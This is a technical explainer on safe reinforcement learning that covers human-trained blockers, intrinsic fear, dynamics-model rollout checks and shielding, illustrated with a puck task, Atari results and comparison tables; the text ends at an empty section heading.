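# Active exploration for safe reinforcement learning: using a learned dynamics model to find disasters before they happen

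## Why is learning by trial and error dangerous, and what does a dynamics model add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The agent has to make mistakes to learn. Mistakes in a video game are harmless, but a robot arm or a car can do serious harm before its controller has learned that the harm was possible. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this. One approach gives the agent a dynamics model, which is a learned model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. The agent uses the model to predict disasters before acting. It also chooses its real experiences for the information they will provide, which researchers call active exploration.

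### A puck and a forbidden zone

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested one such method on a toy task simple enough to illustrate the field's terms. A puck moves in two dimensions from a random starting place to a random target, and must not enter a black area in the middle. Its top speed is 0.025. In one version of the task its maximum acceleration is also 0.025, so it can stop in a single step. In the other it is only 0.002, so the puck has to start braking several steps ahead.

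The *state* is the information that fixes what can happen next: here the puck's position, its velocity and the place of the target. An *action* is a push in some direction. After each push the puck arrives in a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is 100 for reaching the target, −100 for entering the forbidden zone and 0 otherwise. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and entering the zone ends the episode at once. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network whose weights change during training. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

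R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random in an episode. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the 100 points for the target are worth about 61 if they arrive after 50 steps and about 37 if they arrive after 100. Discounting therefore favors reaching the target sooner, and in some episodes the quickest path goes through the black area.

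### Why the puck has to enter the zone first

A *model-free* agent learns from rewards alone. It estimates how much return each action tends to bring and shifts its policy towards the better ones, without predicting where an action will take the puck. Early in training, it has no experience that distinguishes the black area from open floor until an episode ends there with a reward of −100. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states the general rule that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. Raising the penalty to −10,000 would not prevent the first disaster, because the agent receives the penalty only when the disaster happens.

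An agent that has had one disaster is likely to have more. Xu and colleagues estimate that an agent ignoring the zone crosses it in about a quarter of episodes, for an average score of ¾ × 100 − ¼ × 100 = 50. Saunders and colleagues tested whether penalties would teach agents to avoid disasters in three Atari games, in which they declared certain outcomes disastrous. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game. Penalised agents caused far fewer, but their disaster rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. In Pong, the researchers traced the cause to *catastrophic forgetting*. A network that keeps training on fresh experience, in which disasters have become rare, loses what it learned from the old ones. Even after one agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a disastrous action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

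One remedy is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, accept that safety during training is not a concern where an accurate simulator or a massive store of recorded data exists. Much of robotics and driving has neither, and an agent trained in simulation still meets unfamiliar situations when it continues learning in the real world. Saunders and colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

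### A limit on the average, or a ban

A *disaster* (many papers say "catastrophe") is an outcome that the person overseeing the agent finds unacceptable even once, at any point in training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is a disaster even on the first day, whereas driving too slowly for weeks is only bad driving. *Safe exploration* means learning in an environment while avoiding disasters, or keeping them under a set limit, throughout training. The hard part is staying safe throughout, which Yang and colleagues describe as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the final one.

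Researchers differ on what the limit should apply to. A *Markov decision process* is the standard formal description of a task like the puck's: states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a rule for how one state follows another. The most popular safety formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process*, adds a cost c at each step, separate from the reward, and a budget d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

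If the cost is 1 when the puck enters the zone and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then C(π) is the probability of a disaster per episode, because the episode ends on entry. A budget of d = 0.01 allows one disaster per hundred episodes, so a training run of 10,000 episodes could include about a hundred disasters and still satisfy the constraint.

A ban on particular states is stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1, which for the puck means never entering the zone. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that many critical real-world constraints have this form. Its example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface,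 and a single violation can't be undone.

Limits on average cost remain popular because a cost that adds up over an episode has the same mathematical structure as a reward, so much of the existing theory carries over. A strict ban is also impossible to guarantee in some environments, since a gust of wind could push even a well-controlled puck over the line. But *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls a limit on expected cost insufficient in many scenarios, and it is hard to disagree if a disaster is unacceptable even once. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes satisfy the limit only after they have converged, and may exceed it before then. Its own method keeps the limit on average cost but requires the policy used in each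 training episode to satisfy it.

### Learning how the puck moves

A *dynamics model* is a learned function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Training one is ordinary supervised learning, the kind that fits a function to examples. The agent records each transition as a triple: the state s, the action a, and the state s′ that followed. A neural network f guesses s′ from s and a, and training adjusts the weights of f to shrink the average of

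‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

over all recorded transitions. Xu and colleagues train two further networks on the same record. One predicts the reward, the other whether the episode ends.

The network can predict a disaster even if the record contains none. It learns from pushes on open floor how a push changes the puck's velocity, and the same physics normally holds at the edge of the black area. Given a state near the edge and a push towards it, the network predicts that the puck will end up inside. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists avoiding certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to.

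However, the dynamics model predicts only where the puck will be, not whether that place is forbidden. That information has to come from somewhere else. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), an engineer lists the unsafe states in advance. In Xu and colleagues' method, a second set of networks learns to imitate a human's judgement of which states are unsafe.

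An agent with a dynamics model still needs a safe way to start learning. Vignola and colleagues note that without some prior assumption about the dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe, so the problem is not well posed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the first 100,000 steps of experience come from random actions, before the safety checks begin. This is harmless in simulation, but a real machine would need some other protection during those steps.

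### Ensembles, and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the floor near the zone is stickier than elsewhere. A single network trained on open floor would predict the puck's motion near the zone with no sign that the prediction was a guess. The usual solution is an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same task. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found five networks enough, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Xu and colleagues used four. The networks agree where data are plentiful, because they have all fitted the same facts, but their predictions can diverge where data are missing.

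Suppose the puck is at 0.300 on the horizontal axis. On parts of the floor it has crossed often, four networks might predict 0.320, 0.321, 0.320 and 0.321 for its next position, while near the zone they might predict 0.305, 0.318, 0.325 and 0.332. The mean is about 0.32 in both cases, but the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is about 400 times larger near the zone. Xu and colleagues use this variance to measure *model uncertainty*, which is caused by a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more. Many papers call it epistemic uncertainty.

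Randomness in the environment itself causes another kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty. If gusts of wind shake the puck, no amount of data will make its next position fully predictable. Chua and colleagues separate this from uncertainty caused by missing data by having each network output a bell curve instead of a single point. The width of each curve reflects the wind, and the spread between the curves reflects the missing data. An exploring agent needs this distinction because, if it were rewarded for visiting whatever it failed to predict, it could stay in the wind indefinitely and learn nothing there.

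In practice the distinction is less clear. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) points out that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise to that model, even if a better sensor would settle it. Disagreement is also only a proxy for error, since networks that share their training data can all be wrong in the same direction. In tests reported in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and actual prediction error was 0.678 under behaviour typical of a policy for the task, but only 0.027 under random behaviour.

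### Memory and planning

A *replay buffer* stores past transitions for use as training examples. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the same buffer can be used to train both the policy and the dynamics model. Disasters are so rare that ordinary transitions would soon crowd them out. Xu and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe transitions separately in their million-step buffer and draw equally from both, which counters catastrophic forgetting.

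*Model-predictive control* chooses actions by making a new plan at every step. The controller generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses the dynamics model to predict the outcome of each, and scores those outcomes. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes where the puck actually went, and plans again from there. For the puck, Xu and colleagues plan ten steps ahead and sample 128 candidate sequences at a time.

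### What the model makes possible

With a dynamics model, the agent can check a plan before acting on it. Running the current policy inside the model produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of predicted future states. If the rollout enters the zone, the agent can choose another action while the real puck is still outside. Dyna-SAuR, a recent system of this kind from Frauenknecht and colleagues, learns a safety filter inside an ensemble model. It cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods based on constrained Markov decision processes, though it offers no rigorous guarantee.

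The agent can also choose which real experience to collect based on what the model would learn from it. Disagreement within the ensemble shows where the model is extrapolating. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Plan2Explore, that rewards the agent for going to those places. On its own, this reward would draw the puck into an unvisited forbidden zone as readily as into any other unvisited place, so a safe version has to weigh the information against the danger.

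A dynamics model also lets the agent search for disasters safely. Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2017 that agents should seek out disasters early in training, because a classifier needs examples to learn to recognise them. In their scheme, a human had to stand ready to block every attempt. Inside a dynamics model, an optimiser can steer an imagined puck into the black area thousands of times, which takes some computation but doesn't move the real puck.

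## How does passive safety inspection work, and which disasters does it miss?

The simplest protection against disasters is *passive safety inspection*, which needs no dynamics model. An overseer checks each action the agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones before they reach the environment. The overseer only reacts to what the agent tries, and doesn't steer the agent towards experience that would reveal where the dangers are.

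### From a human overseer to a trained blocker

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) described an early version for small worlds. When an agent moving around a grid tries to step into a lava pit, the human cancels the move and gives the agent a reward of −200 or worse. A program records that combination of square and move in a table and blocks it from then on. Once the agent has attempted every disastrous move, the table is complete and the human can stop watching.

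A table of the human's decisions is no use in a video game, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to generalise from those decisions. They called their scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL).

In HIRL, a human first watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. If the agent proposes a disastrous action, the human sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The program stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the human blocked the action.

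The researchers then pause the game and train a neural network, the *blocker*, to predict those labels. It gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. A missed disaster is much worse than a false alarm, which only slows the agent's learning, so the researchers start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

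Finally, the blocker takes over from the human, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stays in place permanently, because the agent may propose disastrous actions long after it has learned to play well.

A blocked agent still has to take some action. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues always substituted "up", which moves the paddle away from the forbidden area. In Space Invaders, they kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so that at least one remained available.

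### Results in three Atari games

The researchers chose a different disaster for each game. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, a chase game, it must not lose a life on the first level.

HIRL prevented every disaster in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. One had earned rewards for entering the forbidden area, and the blocker stopped it every time. But entering this area was an unusually easy disaster to recognise, so 120 labelled examples were enough to train the blocker.

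The success in Space Invaders depended on Saunders and colleagues deliberately choosing some of the agent's experience. The agent normally starts on the left of the screen. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that a human would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples of it shooting all three barriers, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

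In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000 with it. At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

The agent could also score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the harder second level. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had started running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed because this position looked unlike others on the screen. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames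 and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Better labels helped, but the blocker still learns from the agent's early behaviour and then has to judge its later behaviour, which may be quite different. The agent also keeps trying things at random, and in Road Runner it is rewarded whenever it finds a disaster that the blocker misses. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for inputs that the blocker gets wrong. They suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

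### How much human time would harder games need?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of disastrous examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must view for each disastrous one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

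The labelling time needed to train a blocker depends heavily on ρ, which is higher for a better-behaved agent. In Pong, ρ was low at first because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden area, but it rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the area. Training the same blocker with an agent that was already this careful would have taken 110 days of labelling.

Disasters that occur only in distant parts of a game also take a lot of human time to catch. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching all those frames would take a year or more. At 0.1 seconds per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, it would take about 350 eight-hour days. They concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games.

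### Why a large penalty does not last

It would be much cheaper to do without the blocker and simply punish the agent for disasters. But the agents that Saunders and colleagues penalised kept causing disasters, even though the penalties were so large that a disaster could never pay. In Pong the penalty exceeded the agent's best possible return by 46 points, and in Road Runner by 15,000. (Their Space Invaders algorithm limited all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of this kind.)

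There were two plausible explanations for the continuing disasters in Pong. The agent chose its actions at random, according to probabilities set by its network, so it might occasionally have picked a bad action by chance. Or it might have been suffering from catastrophic forgetting. To find out, the researchers measured how often an agent protected by HIRL attempted disasters. They switched off the random choice and the learning separately:

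| How the agent chose actions | Was it still learning? | Attempted disasters per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, by probability | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate of attempts. Stopping the learning lowered the rate in both cases. This is good evidence for forgetting, although an agent that must stop learning to stay safe is of limited use.

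The size of the penalty makes little difference here because the penalty affects training only when the training data include a disaster. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) describes the same problem in agents that learn from a replay buffer. New experience pushes old disasters out of the buffer, and the agent then has no examples left to discourage it from repeating them.

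Forgetting is still a problem. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three algorithms trained on four parking tasks in sequence. PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, and the model-based algorithm Drama both forgot earlier tasks. SAC, which reuses stored experience, kept its earlier skills as long as its buffer held enough examples from those tasks.

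An agent can forget a safety rule in the same way. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of household tasks in which it must not tip over a coffee mug. Under a standard algorithm for limiting unsafe behaviour, violations jumped when the task changed, and again when the arm returned to a task it had already practised, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. A second algorithm protected the network weights that were important for earlier tasks and subtracted a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. It avoided the jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the standard algorithm, so the arm may also have had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

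### Intrinsic fear

In work first released in 2016, Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy for forgetting. They train a separate network, the *fear model*, to estimate the probability that the current state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps, called the *fear radius*. The fear model learns from past episodes which states tended to come shortly before a disaster, and doesn't simulate the future.

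Suppose the fear radius is 5 and an episode ends in disaster. The program puts the last five states before the disaster into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. Each round of training draws half its examples from each buffer. Because disasters are rare, the danger buffer can keep every example, so the fear model doesn't forget them.

The agent itself uses Q-learning, which estimates the return Q that each action will bring. Ordinarily, training moves this estimate towards the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a further term:

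r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of danger and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent is therefore still penalised near danger even when its main buffer no longer contains any disasters. Lipton and colleagues also proved that the penalty reduces reward only slightly if good behaviour rarely requires going near danger. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and an optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the average loss is at most λε.

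One test of intrinsic fear used a toy problem in which a player earns more reward for standing higher on a hill but dies by going over the edge. An ordinary agent learned to stay near the top, but with further training it began walking off the right edge every time. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Results in Atari games were less consistent. Intrinsic fear raised the score in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but deaths fell only in Asteroids and stayed about the same in Seaquest.

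The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to react. In Cart-Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the warning came only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20.

They also tried replaying past disasters more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, report that keeping safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers reduced disasters in their version of HIRL. But their agent also had a blocker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the buffers.

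The main weakness of intrinsic fear is that the agent must cause real disasters before the fear model can learn. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by supplying a few example sequences in advance. The agent receives a penalty when its recent observations resemble the examples. It learned to avoid death in a simulated environment where dying ends the episode but carries no penalty of its own. However, someone still has to know what the dangerous situations look like to provide the examples.

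### Locally avoidable and non-local disasters

Saunders and colleagues call a disaster *locally avoidable* if the agent can still prevent it by changing course just before it happens. In Pong, for example, the paddle can always move up at the edge of the forbidden area. A *non-local* disaster has to be prevented earlier. Losing a point in Pong is often non-local, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle, which can brake at the last second if it is moving slowly but has to brake earlier if it is moving fast.

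All the disasters in the HIRL experiments were locally avoidable, so the overseers only had to recognise when one was about to happen and didn't need any skill at the game. We can therefore infer little from the good results in Pong and Space Invaders about driving at speed, or about any other task where the last chance to avoid an accident comes well before it happens.

The puck with weak acceleration from the previous section needs 13 pushes to stop from top speed, so by the time its next move would take it into the forbidden zone, there may be no push that can save it. When Xu and colleagues tested their version of HIRL, it protected the puck that can stop in a single step but did not reliably protect the agent in their four other tasks, which involved the puck with weak acceleration, a robot arm and a four-legged robot.

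That was a somewhat unfair test of HIRL, because the overseers had labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe. They could in principle label the point of no return instead, and the blocker could learn to stop the puck there. But they would then have to judge the braking distance for every speed and direction, and in many tasks people can't do this reliably. Intrinsic fear can learn such warnings without human judgement, since it marks the states leading up to a disaster as dangerous, but the agent has to experience real disasters first. Xu and colleagues instead calculate the warning with a dynamics model.

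### Proposed remedies, and a first attempt with a model

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the human labour. A blocker might learn from fewer examples, especially if humans explained why an action was disastrous instead of only blocking it. The agent might also learn the game faster, so that the human has less to watch. But a fast learner soon stops attempting disasters, which could leave the blocker with too few examples.

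The human could also watch only when necessary. In Montezuma's Revenge, they could take a break while the agent explores familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. This requires a system that never misses a new danger, and researchers are still working on such a system. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned system for real-world training that decides when to take control from the agent, what to do and when to hand control back, while a human stands by as a last resort. But *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cautions that neither human judgement nor learned triage has been shown to detect every unsafe state. It also warns that a late intervention may save an object without preventing a dangerous contact, while an overcautious system may keep the agent from learning much about its own limits.

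They suggested that the agent seek out disasters early, which would save time by lowering ρ. Xu and colleagues later used a mild form of this idea. During human oversight, they withheld the penalty for disasters so the agent would keep attempting them, and they started some episodes near the obstacle. The oversight took about three hours for the puck and the robot arm, and about five hours for the four-legged robot.

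The remaining proposal was to give the agent a dynamics model. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, combined one with a blocker in two small grid worlds, one with fire and the other an island surrounded by water. They trained the model on 50 episodes of random movement, then used it for 150 episodes of model-predictive control. They used the successful episodes to give a model-free agent its starting policy, then trained that agent for another 1,000 episodes. A human blocked dangerous actions for up to the first 1,000 steps, then the blocker took over.

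The table gives the number of disasters during training:

| Method | Grid with fire | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination worked far better than either part alone, but it did not eliminate disasters. Prakash and colleagues think the model helped partly by giving the blocker a better mix of training examples. On the island, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the model-based agent agreed with the human 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on steps from a model-free agent. The model-based blocker clearly improved on false alarms. They also report that it caught a larger share of the dangerous actions on average, but their own figures don't support this. Averaged over the four amounts of training data they tested, it caught 98% and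 the model-free one caught 98.5%.

The model also helped the agent learn the task sooner, which left less time for mistakes. But the blocker checked only the next action, not the longer sequences that the planner generated. Checking one action was enough in these grid worlds, because an agent that moves one square at a time has no momentum and can turn away even when it is next to the water.

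## How does a dynamics model reveal a disaster before it happens?

In Xu and colleagues' method, MBHI (model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention), a blocker evaluates whole predicted rollouts rather than single actions. Before every real action, the program predicts a rollout of the current policy, and the blocker scores each state in it.

### MBHI's safety check

The first step is the blocker, for which a person labels states as disasters or not, at about 0.1 seconds per label. At that speed, 100,000 labels take about 2.8 hours, which roughly matches the three hours of oversight for the puck. But 0.1 seconds per label is eight times as fast as the labelling in Pong, so a real overseer would probably need longer.

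Xu and colleagues train an ensemble of blockers on these labels. Each blocker estimates the probability that the person would call a given state a disaster. For the puck, the blockers only have to learn where the black area is. They don't have to learn how the puck brakes, because the dynamics model predicts where it will end up.

The program then goes through the same steps before every action:

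1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. Each dynamics model predicts the resulting state. The policy chooses an action for that predicted state, the model predicts the state after it, and so on for H steps.
3. The blockers score every predicted state. The program averages the scores at each step h to get a disaster probability p_h.
4. The program takes the highest of these probabilities as the danger D of going ahead: D = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_H).
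5. If D is below a set threshold, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the program blocks it and plans a safer one.

The maximum in step 4 matters because a disaster may occupy only the last few steps of a rollout. Suppose the puck is heading for the black area and the ten averages are 0.01 for each of the first five steps, then 0.05, 0.30, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.97. The maximum is 0.97, so the program blocks the action under any reasonable threshold. The mean is 0.32, so a program that used the mean with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the action.

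The averaging in step 3 is less cautious. If one of four blockers outputs 1 for a state and the others output 0, the average is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the action through. A lower threshold catches such cases but, as in HIRL, blocks more harmless actions.

### Replacing the blocked action

When MBHI blocks an action, it plans a replacement by model-predictive control instead of using a fixed substitute, such as HIRL's upward move in Pong. It repeats the check at the next step, so the policy regains control as soon as its proposed actions look safe.

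The formula for scoring candidate sequences appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it adds the predicted probability of disaster to the reward, so a sequence that runs through the black area gets a higher score for doing so. The surrounding text describes a planner that avoids danger, so the disaster probability almost certainly needs a minus sign, which anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should add.

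Planning takes much more computation than checking, so it makes sense to plan only when the check fails. Checking a ten-step rollout in four dynamics models takes 40 predictions, while planning with 128 sequences of ten actions takes at least 1,280.

### How many steps ahead?

The rollout has to be long enough to cover the steps the puck needs to stop. The puck with weak acceleration has a top speed of 0.025 per step, and each push changes its speed by at most 0.002, so it needs 13 pushes to stop from top speed.

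If each push takes effect before the puck moves, a puck braking from top speed covers 0.023 in the first step, 0.021 in the second, and so on down to 0.001 in the twelfth, for a total of 0.144. (The usual formula for braking distance, v²/2a, gives 0.156.) A puck travelling towards the black area at top speed can no longer stop in time once it is closer than 0.144.

A one-step check like HIRL's covers only the next 0.025, so it detects the black area several steps too late.

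To work out how many steps are enough, suppose the policy keeps the puck at top speed towards the black area. A check of H steps covers a distance of 0.025 × H. In the worst case, the black area lies just beyond that distance at one check, and the puck moves another 0.025 before the next check detects it. The remaining distance still has to be enough for braking:

0.025 × (H − 1) ≥ 0.144

This gives H ≥ 6.8, so seven steps are enough. If the push takes effect only after the puck has moved, the braking distance rises to 0.169 and eight steps are needed. MBHI uses ten. When the puck is moving at top speed, MBHI detects the black area from at least 0.225 away, and a puck that brakes fully from there stops about 0.08 short of it.

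A seven-step check can protect a puck that needs 13 steps to stop because the rollout continues at full speed, whereas a braking puck travels at half its original speed on average. The rollout therefore reaches the obstacle in about half the time that braking would take. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, and treat the full stopping time as an upper limit on how far ahead the agent must plan.

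For the puck with strong acceleration, the braking distance is zero and a one-step check is enough.

### Disasters during training

Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with their version of HIRL and three methods that have no safety check, STEVE, DDPG and PPO. STEVE uses a dynamics model to learn faster, while DDPG and PPO are model-free. They tested the methods on five tasks, training each with five random seeds.

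MBHI caused fewer disasters than these methods and learned faster. The paper shows the disaster counts only in graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. The comparison with STEVE is useful because STEVE also has a dynamics model. An agent can have a model that would predict a disaster and still cause the disaster if it uses the model only to estimate future rewards.

The disaster counts for DDPG and PPO need more careful interpretation, because a low count is good evidence of safety only if the agent also does its task well. An agent that has learned almost nothing may drift around near its starting point and cause few disasters, while one that has learned to hurry towards the target may cut through the black area and cause more.

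*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a safety system overrode the learned policy at every step. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. The robot earned a bonus for each step it stayed upright and a further reward for forward speed. It never fell, but it scored exactly 1,000 points, the bonus for staying upright through all 1,000 steps, so it apparently made no forward progress.

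### What a longer rollout costs

D is a maximum over the steps in MBHI's check, so for a fixed policy and model, adding steps can raise D but never lower it. A longer check catches more disasters but also blocks more actions. Prediction errors also build up along the rollout, so the later steps are the least reliable.

Xu and colleagues varied the rollout length, among other settings. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a related kind of check. Its agents learn in five small worlds of 202 to 2,000 states. Each agent knows which states can follow which, and estimates the probabilities from experience. A *shield*, a program that restricts the agent's actions, normally allows an action only if the chance of disaster over the next h steps can stay at or below 5%.

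In three of the worlds, changing h from 6 to 200 made little difference to safety. In the other two, a short look-ahead failed badly. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes that ended in disaster, over 100 training runs:

| Steps ahead (h) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: disasters | Gravity: reward | Gravity: disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
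| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead prevented the disasters. One that looked 75 steps ahead did no better than one that looked six steps ahead, because neither looked far enough to rule out the dangerous road before the agent had to choose.

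In Gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Each increase in h made the agent somewhat safer but reduced its reward, and at 200 steps it earned almost nothing. The shield became stricter as h grew because the same 5% limit had to cover more steps.

The right rollout length varies by task because it depends on the longest delay between the last decision that could prevent a disaster and the disaster itself. For a puck or a car, an engineer can calculate this delay from the brakes. In a world like Crossroads, someone would already have to know about the dangerous road to work out the delay.

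### Extending the rollout with a critic

A safety check can cover more steps than the model predicts. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) apply a check like MBHI's to Atari games, using the world model DreamerV3. They argue that long rollouts are impractical because errors accumulate, so they stop each rollout after 15 steps and use a *safety critic* to estimate what happens afterwards. The critic is a network that estimates the total future penalty for breaking safety rules if the agent follows the policy from a given state. The program adds the critic's estimate for the last imagined state to the penalties from the rollout, which extends the check to 30 steps.

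The world model's predictions are partly random, so the program generates 512 rollouts for each decision. It accepts the proposed action only if at least 99% of them are safe, so six unsafe rollouts block it. If the action is blocked, a second policy, trained only to minimise cost, chooses the action instead.

The check reduced violations in all five games, by very different amounts:

| Game | Violations without the check | Violations with the check |
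|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 |

These figures come from a single training run of ten million steps per game, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In Enduro, a racing game in which the agent must not crash, two model-free algorithms with no safety check caused fewer violations than the protected agent, and Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation. Even the best result in the table is about one violation per 900 steps, which would be far too many if each one were a disaster. The agent has little protection early in training because it has to learn the world model, the critic and the backup policy from scratch.

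*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026) relies on a critic alone, a network that estimates from its current input whether the system will stay safe for the next H steps. A filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps this estimate on the safe side. Lipton and colleagues' fear model also estimated danger over a fixed number of steps, but the new critic is used to change the action itself and not only the reward.

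### Is there still a way back?

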